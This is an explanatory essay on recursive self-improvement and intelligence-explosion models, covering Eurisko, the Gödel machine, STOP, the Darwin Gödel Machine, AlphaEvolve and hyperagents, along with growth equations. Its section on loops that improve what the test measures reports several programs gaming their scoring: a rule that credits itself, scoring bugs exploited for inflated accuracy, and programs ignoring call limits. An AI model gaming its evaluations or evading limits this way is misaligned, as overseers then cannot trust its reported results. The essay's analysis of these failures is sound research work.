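| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Does it require self-improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves that let us predict when AI will arrive | No |
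| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict what follows | No, only superintelligence |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones, which closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, up to physical limits | Yes |

Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, for instance, assumes that superhuman minds will neither surprise us nor change the speed of progress. He found it "very annoying" when people blended the three into "Singularity paste".

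Yudkowsky says that Vinge originally used "singularity" to mean an event horizon, a point beyond which we can't predict the future. A superintelligence that never improved itself could be enough to produce one, but it would have to affect the world. If its owners used it only to check tax returns, the future would be about as predictable as before. The strong version of the claim, that nothing after that point can be predicted, seems overstated. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves only an equally good player could predict, but a much weaker player could still predict that Deep Blue would win.

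Yudkowsky's definition of an intelligence explosion includes self-improvement, so calling self-improvement a precondition adds very little. The improver needn't be an AI, since his own example is people with brain-computer interfaces who design better interfaces. Chan and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any sufficiently dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Ord's tenfold speed-up would meet their definition but not Yudkowsky's, so two people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion requires self-improvement.

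### How strong is "precondition"?

Self-improvement isn't logically necessary for a singularity. People could build a superintelligence by themselves, and growth can accelerate because the number of minds increases, even if each mind stays the same. But accelerating growth does require some kind of feedback loop, unless something outside keeps pushing it.

The better argument for self-improvement is that it is faster than other feedback loops. Human populations take decades to double. Chips are quicker, but new ones usually depend on years of manufacturing and construction. Improved AI software can start on the next improvement almost immediately, so it is the only one of these loops that could plausibly repeat many times within a year.

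If the stock of hardware is fixed, the other feedback loops more or less disappear. Running more copies then requires more efficient software, and getting better minds requires more capable software. A software-driven intelligence explosion that keeps accelerating therefore requires recursive self-improvement, almost by definition. Over several decades, with time to build new factories and power plants, recursive self-improvement is one of several routes to a singularity, though probably the fastest.

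## How far have programs that rewrite themselves got?

Researchers have built programs that get better, sometimes much better, at their tasks by rewriting parts of themselves. In one 2026 experiment, a program also became measurably better at producing improvements. None of these programs has kept improving faster and faster. Nearly all change only the scaffold around a language model, and their gains tend to shrink over time.

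### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built an early self-modifying program, Eurisko, around 1980. It used rules of thumb, such as "look at extreme cases", and gave each rule a numerical score for its worth. Eurisko stored its rules in the same format as the things they worked on, so one rule could modify another or itself.

Lenat entered Eurisko in a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. The program fought simulated battles overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results in the morning and threw out the bad ideas. Its fleets won the US national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. In his 1983 paper on the program, Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

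One of Eurisko's new rules quickly rose to nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that all it did was look for valuable discoveries and add its own name to the list of discoverers.

Eurisko invented some useful rules, which made it a better player and slightly better at improving itself. But it depended on Lenat to guide it, and it never began to improve rapidly on its own. Lenat came to believe that a program like this needed far more general knowledge, and in 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

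### The Gödel machine

Eurisko tried changes to see what happened. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was worth making. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher, which run side by side. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its environment, its own starting software and the rewards it can earn. Jiang Zhang and colleagues set out how it works:

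1. The proof searcher goes through possible proofs about possible rewrites.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite at a particular time, t₁, has higher expected utility than not making it.
3. If it finds one, it checks that the proof is valid and that t₁ hasn't already passed.
4. The machine then runs the rewrite, which can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. Only the clock and the incoming data are off limits.

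Utility here means the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The condition for a rewrite is:

u(rewrite at t₁) > u(don't rewrite at t₁)

The right-hand side covers everything the machine might do if it waits, including finding a better rewrite later. A proof therefore shows that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, which is a stronger result than showing that the new version is better than the old one. The comparison also includes the rewrite's effect on the machine's ability to improve itself, so making later improvements harder to find counts against a rewrite.

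The guarantee holds only if the axioms are correct, though, and it covers only rewrites for which the machine finds a proof. If it never finds one, it keeps running its original software. Nobody has made the full design practical, so there are no performance figures.

### The Löb obstacle

Relying on proof creates a more specific problem when a machine tries to build a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does.

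Suppose the machine accepts only what it can prove in a formal theory T, and its successor will also use T to decide what to do. The machine can't check all of the successor's future proofs in advance, because the successor will prove things the machine hasn't considered. It needs a general guarantee that whatever T proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It applies to any theory strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic:

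If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

Let P be the statement "0 = 1". The general guarantee would require T to prove "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T would then also prove that 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore can't provide this guarantee about itself.

The machine could still approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. But that successor could approve only a machine with a still weaker theory, so the machines' reasoning would weaken with every generation. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013.

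Löb's theorem is less of a barrier to self-improvement than it first appears. It blocks a general proof of trustworthiness, but the machine could still prove, for instance, that a faster sorting routine gives the same answers as the old one. Jiang Zhang and colleagues avoid the obstacle by requiring only approximate trust over a limited number of steps. Later practical systems aren't stopped by the theorem because they use tests instead of proofs, but tests can't guarantee that the next version will behave well in untested cases.

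### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, begin with a short program called an improver. Given some code and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. STOP then gives the improver its own code to improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here I is the improver, t is the round, L is the language model, and û scores an improver by the quality of its solutions to a set of test tasks. The old improver appears twice because it is applied to itself.

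The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten 0s and 1s, with a label that shows whether certain hidden positions contain an odd number of 1s. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings.

Average performance rose over the first few rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%, even though GPT-3.5 started at 65%, slightly above GPT-4's 61%. The strategies GPT-3.5 generated were often sensible, but the code was too simple or wrong. One strategy was to change random bits of text, which did little harm to a short solution but could break the much longer improver. In other runs the winning improver returned its input unchanged, and nothing improved after that.

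STOP's scores measure the ability to make improvements more directly than most, because the program being tested is itself an improver. Zelikman and colleagues took an improver that GPT-4 had produced after four rounds and tested it on five new tasks. It beat the original on all five, but by very different amounts. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

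So the program had become better at improving other code. Zelikman and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily make it better at improving itself. They also say that STOP isn't full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced the proofs with coding tests. They considered the benefit of most changes impossible to prove in practice. For example, a new testing tool might help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's underlying model was trained.

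The system starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, suggests a new feature and writes it into its own code. The child then tries 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough, and the most promising agents try 200. Any child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

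After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language models' weights stayed fixed, so the gains came from the scaffold. For instance, the agents learned to view particular lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

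The archive of earlier versions was important. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only its latest version did less well.

There is also some evidence that the agents became better at making improvements. In a control experiment, the original agent made all the changes, however good the newer agents were. Progress tapered off quickly in that experiment, while the full system continued to improve. The evidence is indirect because the experiment didn't measure the ability to make improvements separately. The researchers assumed that an agent that was better at coding would also be better at editing its own code, which is plausible when both tasks are programming.

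The final SWE-bench agent did about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems of the time. The researchers don't know whether a longer run would have produced an agent that matched those systems.

### AlphaEvolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine improved an agent, but nobody then used that agent to build better models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has used Gemini models to improve code that trains Gemini models.

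AlphaEvolve needs a person to supply instructions, some starting code and an evaluator that scores programs, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). Language models then suggest changes, the evaluator runs the new programs, and the best correct ones go into a database that the next round starts from. The database keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

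Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one important kernel (a small piece of code that runs a heavily used calculation on the chips) by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%.

Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so for total training time to fall by 1%, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training would have been only about 5% shorter. On a three-month training run, the 1% saving is a little under a day.

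Google also used the system to find a better way of scheduling tasks, which Google Cloud says recovers 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources on average. The time saved for engineers may be more important, since Google DeepMind says that this kind of kernel work now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort.

AlphaEvolve therefore creates a feedback loop, in which one Gemini model helps to train the next one faster. But the loop is weak, because even if every generation cut training time by another 1%, halving it would take 69 generations. AlphaEvolve also doesn't rewrite its own search procedure, so it gets better at making improvements mainly when Google gives it a better model.

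### The self-modifying agents of 2026

Much of the newer work tries to fix the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that the best coder is also the best improver. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from late 2025, judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, not just by its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine's designers had found a mismatch between agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further improvement. Live-SWE-agent instead changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without a separate improvement phase, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

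*Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems typically showed the agent one failed attempt at one task. The new system can also show the agent its own attempts at several tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. These comparisons should help the agent tell a general weakness from bad luck.

*Hyperagents* (Jenny Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of a program's ability to make improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turned test results into instructions for the next change, and that step stayed fixed. A hyperagent puts the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, which can edit both.

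The newer system did about as well as the older one on Polyglot and much better on two tasks that weren't ordinary coding: predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. Accuracy on paper acceptance rose from 0 to 0.71, but the starting score is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. When researchers adapted the older system to these tasks by hand, the difference between the systems was no longer statistically significant.

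The researchers then took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems. The improving part had 50 attempts to produce a better grader, but it couldn't change itself during the test. The table shows how much the best grader's accuracy rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What carried over from the earlier practice | Gain in accuracy |
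|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the part that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the part that makes improvements | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the part of the program that makes improvements, so these programs had become better at improving, and the skill carried over to a new subject. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing on the same test. The hyperagents had added ways to store lessons from earlier rounds and track which changes had helped, both of which are useful for almost any job. Some of the gain probably came from fixing the answer format, since the graders had also started at 0 because of formatting.

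But the advantage didn't last. When Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds, experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and beginners reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The experienced ones had already reached 0.63 in 50 attempts with the improving part frozen, so the longer run gained them almost nothing. They reached about the same plateau as the beginners, but sooner. The researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

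### Why changing the scaffold should run out

A better scaffold can help a badly set up model a lot, but there is less left to fix once the model has good tools and the right information.

Making several attempts at a problem and picking the best one has diminishing returns. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem and each attempt is independent, three attempts give it a 49% chance of at least one success, ten give it 89%, and thirty give it 99.9%. The last twenty attempts add only about 11 percentage points. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, extra attempts don't help at all. Picking the right answer is also difficult, especially if the same model has to do it.

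The model also limits the search for better scaffolds, because it proposes and writes the changes. Jenny Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training code to update the model too.

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a formal version of this argument. It treats the agent's code and archive as changeable, and the model, code repositories and test feedback as outside resources. If those resources stay the same, one unchanging program with access to them could simulate the whole series of self-edits, so the edits can't make anything possible that was impossible in principle before. The result doesn't show how far away this limit is. Because it assumes unlimited time, it also doesn't rule out a new scaffold that does a century's work in an hour.

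A better model can raise the limit on what a self-rewriting program achieves. The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved its SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the improvements to the scaffold carried over to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the newer model, the original scaffold scored 19% and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

### A loop improves what its test measures

All of these systems keep a change because it does well on a test. They therefore tend to keep changes that raise the score without improving the program, and they won't reject a change for harm that the test doesn't detect.

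Eurisko's name-adding rule was an early case of a program exploiting how it was scored, and STOP produced a stranger one. Some of its programs returned their predictions in an unexpected shape, and the scoring code gave them an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. Early versions of STOP also limited how often programs could call the language model. Programs that ignored the limits scored higher, so the loop selected them.

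*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes improved a lot, but their results on data kept out of the search lagged behind the scores that AlphaEvolve was optimising. People had to work out why, fix the set-up and run it again. In *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports similar trouble from two years of building these systems, including changes that pass benchmarks and then fail in real use.

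An improvement can still sometimes spread beyond the test that selected it, even though the loop can't select for that. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, with no previous exposure to that benchmark. The best Polyglot agent gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5%, up from 20%.

An AI that judges its own work may still need a fixed test. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite research in which language models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often got worse. Schlak reports that Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, considers verification the real obstacle to autonomous systems. Yang says the loop may stop after the first round if the AI can't tell whether its new version is any good. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a newer system, tries to improve the evaluator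 and the agents together, but something still has to judge whether the evaluator is getting better.

### The introspection threshold

Jiang Zhang and colleagues think the deeper reason self-improvement stalls is that today's systems don't have a good enough model of themselves. They compare this to an idea John von Neumann developed in the 1940s. He noticed that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have offspring at least as complex as they are. He argued that a machine above a certain level of complexity could do the same if it carried a description of itself.

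They suggest that the equivalent for self-improvement is introspection, meaning the ability to simulate one's own operation, not consciousness. A program can contain its own description. Programmers have long written "quines", which print their own source code by filling in a stored template with a copy of itself. The paper uses a more general result, Kleene's second recursion theorem, to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version.

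The paper proves three main things about such programs:

- Starting from a program of this kind, some series of self-edits can reach any other program.
- A finite system that can deliberately edit any part of itself, without getting a copy of its code from outside, must contain a complete description of itself and a way to read it. To change one part and leave everything else alone, it has to be able to write out everything else.
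- No procedure can decide, for every possible new version, whether it is an improvement.

The first result poses a problem for safety because a program that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite any safety rule stored in it. If a rule must always hold, something outside the program has to enforce it.

The "introspection threshold" is a conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of self-description. The evidence on how well current language models can introspect is mixed. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. A study of 21 models found no such advantage when they judged their own knowledge of grammar.

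The theorems prove less about real self-improvement than the name suggests, because being able to reach any program is very different from finding a better one. In the proof of the first result, the program goes through possible pieces of text one after another and accepts all of them, which would take an extremely long time to produce anything useful.

The second result applies only to systems that get no outside copy of their code and can edit every part of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents open their own files, and they more than doubled their scores without being able to change the model. The researchers would fairly say that these agents aren't fully autonomous, but the theorems don't show that a loop with outside help has to stall.

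## When does a self-improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

The hyperagents got better at making improvements but still reached a plateau, so getting better at improving isn't enough to keep a loop going. The size of each gain compared with the one before also matters.

### A chain of gains

Suppose the first improvement is worth one unit, and every improvement makes possible another that is m times as large. The total gain is:

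1 + m + m² + m³ + …

If m is ½, the total stays below twice the first gain, as in the shrinking series of machines that Good's argument allows. For any m below 1, the total approaches a limit S, measured in multiples of the first gain. Everything after the first gain is a copy of the whole chain multiplied by m, so S = 1 + mS, which gives S = 1/(1 − m). The limit is 10 times the first gain when m is 0.9, and 100 times when m is 0.99.

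If m is exactly 1, every gain is as large as the first and the gains never stop. If m is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. If m is just below 1, the gains shrink, but their total can still be many times the first gain.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A neutron that hits a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons, which either split other atoms or escape. The pile's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, and it corresponds to m.

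A few uranium atoms always split on their own, and their neutrons kept starting new chains in the pile. While the factor was below 1, every chain died out. Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and each time the neutron count climbed to a new level and stayed there. Then Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that the count would keep rising. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

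The factor m at that point was only 1.0006. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, when the products of earlier splits break down, and the pile needed these late neutrons to push m above 1. If m had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So m determines whether a chain grows, but how fast it grows also depends on how long each round takes.

Yudkowsky uses the reactor to set out three possibilities for AI, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent. In an "intelligence fizzle", the factor is below 1 because returns on research shrink quickly. For example, w units of work might bring a gain of only log(w). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work would bring a gain of 6.908. Reinvesting it would raise the gain to only 6.915, and the next round would add less than 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion",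 the factor is just above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. In an "intelligence explosion", the factor is well above 1, because an AI can put its gains into faster processing and better algorithms for itself, whereas human inventors have never been able to upgrade their own brains.

The reactor's multiplication factor stayed the same as the number of neutrons grew, so the number grew exponentially and no faster. But an AI's ability to find improvements might instead rise as it becomes more capable, or fall as it uses up the easy ones.

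### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for both possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, explains that he expected optimisation power to climb faster after a "crossover", when the AI begins to drive most of its own improvement.

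The guide uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its own staff spend 0.5% of their working time searching the web, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time and speeds up the next round of work by about as much. In the chain of gains, m would be about 0.005, and all the later rounds together would add about 0.5% of the first gain.

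Bostrom thought that rising optimisation power alone could take AI from human level to superintelligence in anywhere from minutes to years. The guide describes his formula as "true by definition", which is a problem as well as a strength. Bostrom gave no units for optimisation power or recalcitrance, so the formula fits any speed of progress. We can't use it to predict anything without a further claim about how the two change as the AI improves.

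Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers two such claims, both assuming that the AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom never considered rising recalcitrance. According to the guide, Bostrom expected it for several ways of raising intelligence, including better diet and public health, where returns diminish steeply.

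But Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall for AI. A summary of David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* says that Bostrom based this on the history of computing, which suggested that machine intelligence had doubled every 18 months. If human effort stayed constant, recalcitrance must have halved with each doubling. Once the AI supplies the effort, each doubling of its intelligence would double the effort and halve the recalcitrance, so progress would become four times as fast.

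Thorstad finds this implausible. The assumption about effort is one weakness. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that people have had to put more and more labour into keeping Moore's law going. If effort rose, recalcitrance fell by less than the steady doublings suggest, and it didn't fall at all if effort doubled as often as intelligence did.

### The growth law

A single equation covers all of these cases:

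dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that improves, and dA/dt is how fast it is rising. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent, p, determines how much a larger A speeds up further growth.

Doubling times show the effect of p most clearly. Once A has doubled, doubling it again requires twice the increase, but A also grows 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^p = 2^(1−p) times as long as the last.

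| p | What could produce it in Bostrom's formula, if effort doubles whenever intelligence does | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recalcitrance doubles too | 2 times as long | Linear |
| 0.5 | Recalcitrance rises 1.41-fold | 1.41 times as long | Quadratic |
| 1 | Recalcitrance stays the same | The same | Exponential |
| 1.5 | Recalcitrance falls to 0.71 of its old value | 0.71 times as long | Faster than exponential, with a finite-time singularity |
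| 2 | Recalcitrance halves | Half as long | Faster than exponential, with a finite-time singularity |

In this equation, any p above 1 makes the doublings shrink fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time.

The growth law doesn't explain where p comes from. For that, researchers have borrowed a model of how inventors produce ideas.

### Effort and difficulty

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995. Applied to AI, it says:

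dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so if A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the "stepping-on-toes effect".

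The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli says AI researchers have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Later researchers can't make these discoveries again, so they have to look for harder ones.

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage rate of growth:

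(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides this rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the percentage rate halves each time software efficiency doubles.

Saying that research is getting "harder" can be misleading, because each extra unit of A can get easier to add while each doubling gets harder. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5. Compared with raising A from 1 to 2, raising it from 100 to 101 takes only about an eighth as much research, but raising it from 100 to 200 takes ten times as much. Someone who measures additions and someone who measures doublings could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same history. Doublings matter for the loop because they determine how much AI labour the owner can run.

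A fixed team can't keep efficiency growing exponentially in this model, but a growing team can. Suppose the number of researchers doubles once a year. To keep the percentage growth rate steady, the extra labour has to cancel out the extra difficulty exactly. That happens when A doubles λ/β times a year. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

The parameter r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles, if research effort grows steadily. With no duplication, r is 1/β. For instance, if β is 0.5, doubling cumulative research makes the software four times as efficient, which is two doublings.

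### AI as the workforce

So far, L could stand for human researchers. A loop forms when AI does the research, because better software then adds to the workforce. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers. If it makes the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000.

In general, the amount of AI labour is the amount of hardware, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

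L = C × A

Replacing L in the research law gives:

dA/dt = δ (C × A)^λ A^(1−β)

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

A now appears only once, because multiplying powers of the same quantity adds their exponents. If hardware is fixed, δ C^λ is just a constant. The equation therefore has the same form as the growth law, with:

p = 1 + λ − β

The loop accelerates when p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. Both p and r equal 1 at the threshold, but they usually have different values elsewhere. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. The letter r can mean either quantity in the original papers, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the exponent called p here.

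The hardware term affects the pace but not the threshold. If there is no duplication, a company with ten times as many chips goes through the same stages ten times as fast. A loop that would fade on a thousand chips would also fade on a million, as long as the number of chips stays fixed.

### Three worked cases

This calculation assumes that λ is 1, meaning that no effort is duplicated. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the AI workforce also doubles, and the research needed for the next doubling rises by a factor of 2^β. Each doubling therefore takes 2^β/2 times as long as the one before.

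| β | r | p | Research needed for each doubling | AI labour available | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | × 1.41 | × 2 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | × 2 | × 2 | × 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.75 | × 2.38 | × 2 | × 1.19 |

If the first doubling takes a year in each case, the loops separate like this:

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
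| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 14 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 16 days | 12 months | 57 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before (m = 0.71). In theory, infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4 years. A real system may not be able to keep up that pace, because each trip around the loop takes some time. When r is 1, growth stays exponential. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the last.

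Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, including the one that accelerates, so diminishing returns don't by themselves stop a loop from speeding up. A loop speeds up when AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. With an r of 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the one before, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it.

### What a fading loop can still do

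In this model, a loop with r below 1 slows down in percentage terms but never stops. Unlike a neutron, which disappears when it splits an atom, an AI system that has found one improvement can look for another. With an r of 0.8, software efficiency rises roughly with the fourth power of time, so it gains more each year than the year before, although each gain is a smaller percentage of the total.

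In the worked case with an r of 0.8, software becomes about 70 times as efficient after ten years. Without the loop, it would become only about 6.5 times as efficient, because the AI workforce would stay at its original size instead of growing with the gains.

Such a loop can keep growing exponentially if its owner's stock of chips doubles at regular intervals. Each doubling of hardware doubles AI labour, which in the long run brings 0.8 doublings of efficiency. Those add 0.8 doublings of labour, which bring another 0.64, and so on. This is the same chain of gains as before, with r in place of m, and it adds up to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so AI labour would eventually double five times for every doubling of hardware. Like Fermi's pile with the rod still partly in, the loop can't sustain itself, but it greatly amplifies what comes in from outside.

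A fading loop may also start fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) treats the initial speed-up from automating AI research as separate from r. Its median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast, and it assumes that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months. If those figures are right but r is only 0.8, with a λ of 1, progress would start at eight times the old pace and slow to the old pace after twelve doublings. Those doublings would make the software about 4,000 times as efficient in 14 months instead of three years.

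So we can't judge from r alone how dramatic a loop would be. Growth also looks similar at first whether r is just above or just below 1. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, three doublings take 2.8 years with an r of 1.1 and 3.2 years with an r of 0.9. Ten doublings take 7.7 and 14.5 years, respectively. Someone watching the early stages might have trouble telling whether r was above or below 1.

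Two loops with the same r can accelerate at different rates. If λ falls from 1 to 0.4 and β from 0.5 to 0.2, r is still 2, but p falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Each doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71. The loop still accelerates, but more gently, because duplicated effort makes a growing workforce less useful. All the doublings together take 7.7 times as long as the first, compared with 3.4 times before.

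### When r changes

The worked cases treat λ and β as constants, so r never changes. This simplifies the mathematics, but there is no strong reason to expect it to hold over a very long run of improvements. In this model, progress can continue forever even as ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a by-product of its simple equations. In reality, software might approach a limit.

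Benthall notes, for example, that a system that makes predictions can't improve a calculation that is already exact or run faster than its hardware allows. To improve further, it needs better hardware or data, which it can't get just by rewriting itself. He concludes that the chance of an intelligence explosion from self-modification alone is negligible. But these limits may be far off, and a loop could accelerate for a long time before reaching them.

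Forethought's model assumes that software efficiency has a limit, and that r falls by a fixed amount each time efficiency doubles, reaching zero at the limit. Suppose r starts at 2 and the limit is 40 doublings away, or about a trillion-fold, which is within the range Forethought considers plausible. Then r would fall by 0.05 with each doubling and reach 1 after 20 doublings. The loop would speed up until the software was about a million times as efficient, and slow down after that. If r started at 1.2 with the same limit, the loop would speed up for fewer than seven doublings, or about a hundredfold gain. Forethought says that r might fall in some other way, and that this version could be too aggressive or too conservative.

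The need for inputs other than labour can also lower r. The research law used so far assumes that research needs only labour, but testing an idea also takes computing power. Forethought's model combines labour (L) and experimental computing power (C) as L^α × C^(1−α), where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1. With hardware fixed, doubling the AI workforce then multiplies research input by only 2^α, and r becomes λα/β. If α is 0.5, an r of 2 drops to 1, and a loop that would have accelerated grows only exponentially.

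### More workers or better ones?

Because A measures efficiency, these equations describe an explosion in the number of AI workers, while each worker's ability stays the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats its result as something of a lower bound, since AI could also use its research time to make itself smarter, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. But that assumes AI can already do AI research as well as people can. If it can't, the model may be too optimistic, because progress would still depend on humans for some of the work.

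Tadepalli uses separate values of r for efficiency and capability, the range of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the other tasks still depend on people, who slow the research down. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more kinds of task, and the total supply of AI labour doesn't grow. In his model the lower of the two values decides the outcome, so the loop keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

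## Could the loop ever run fast enough to reach a true singularity?

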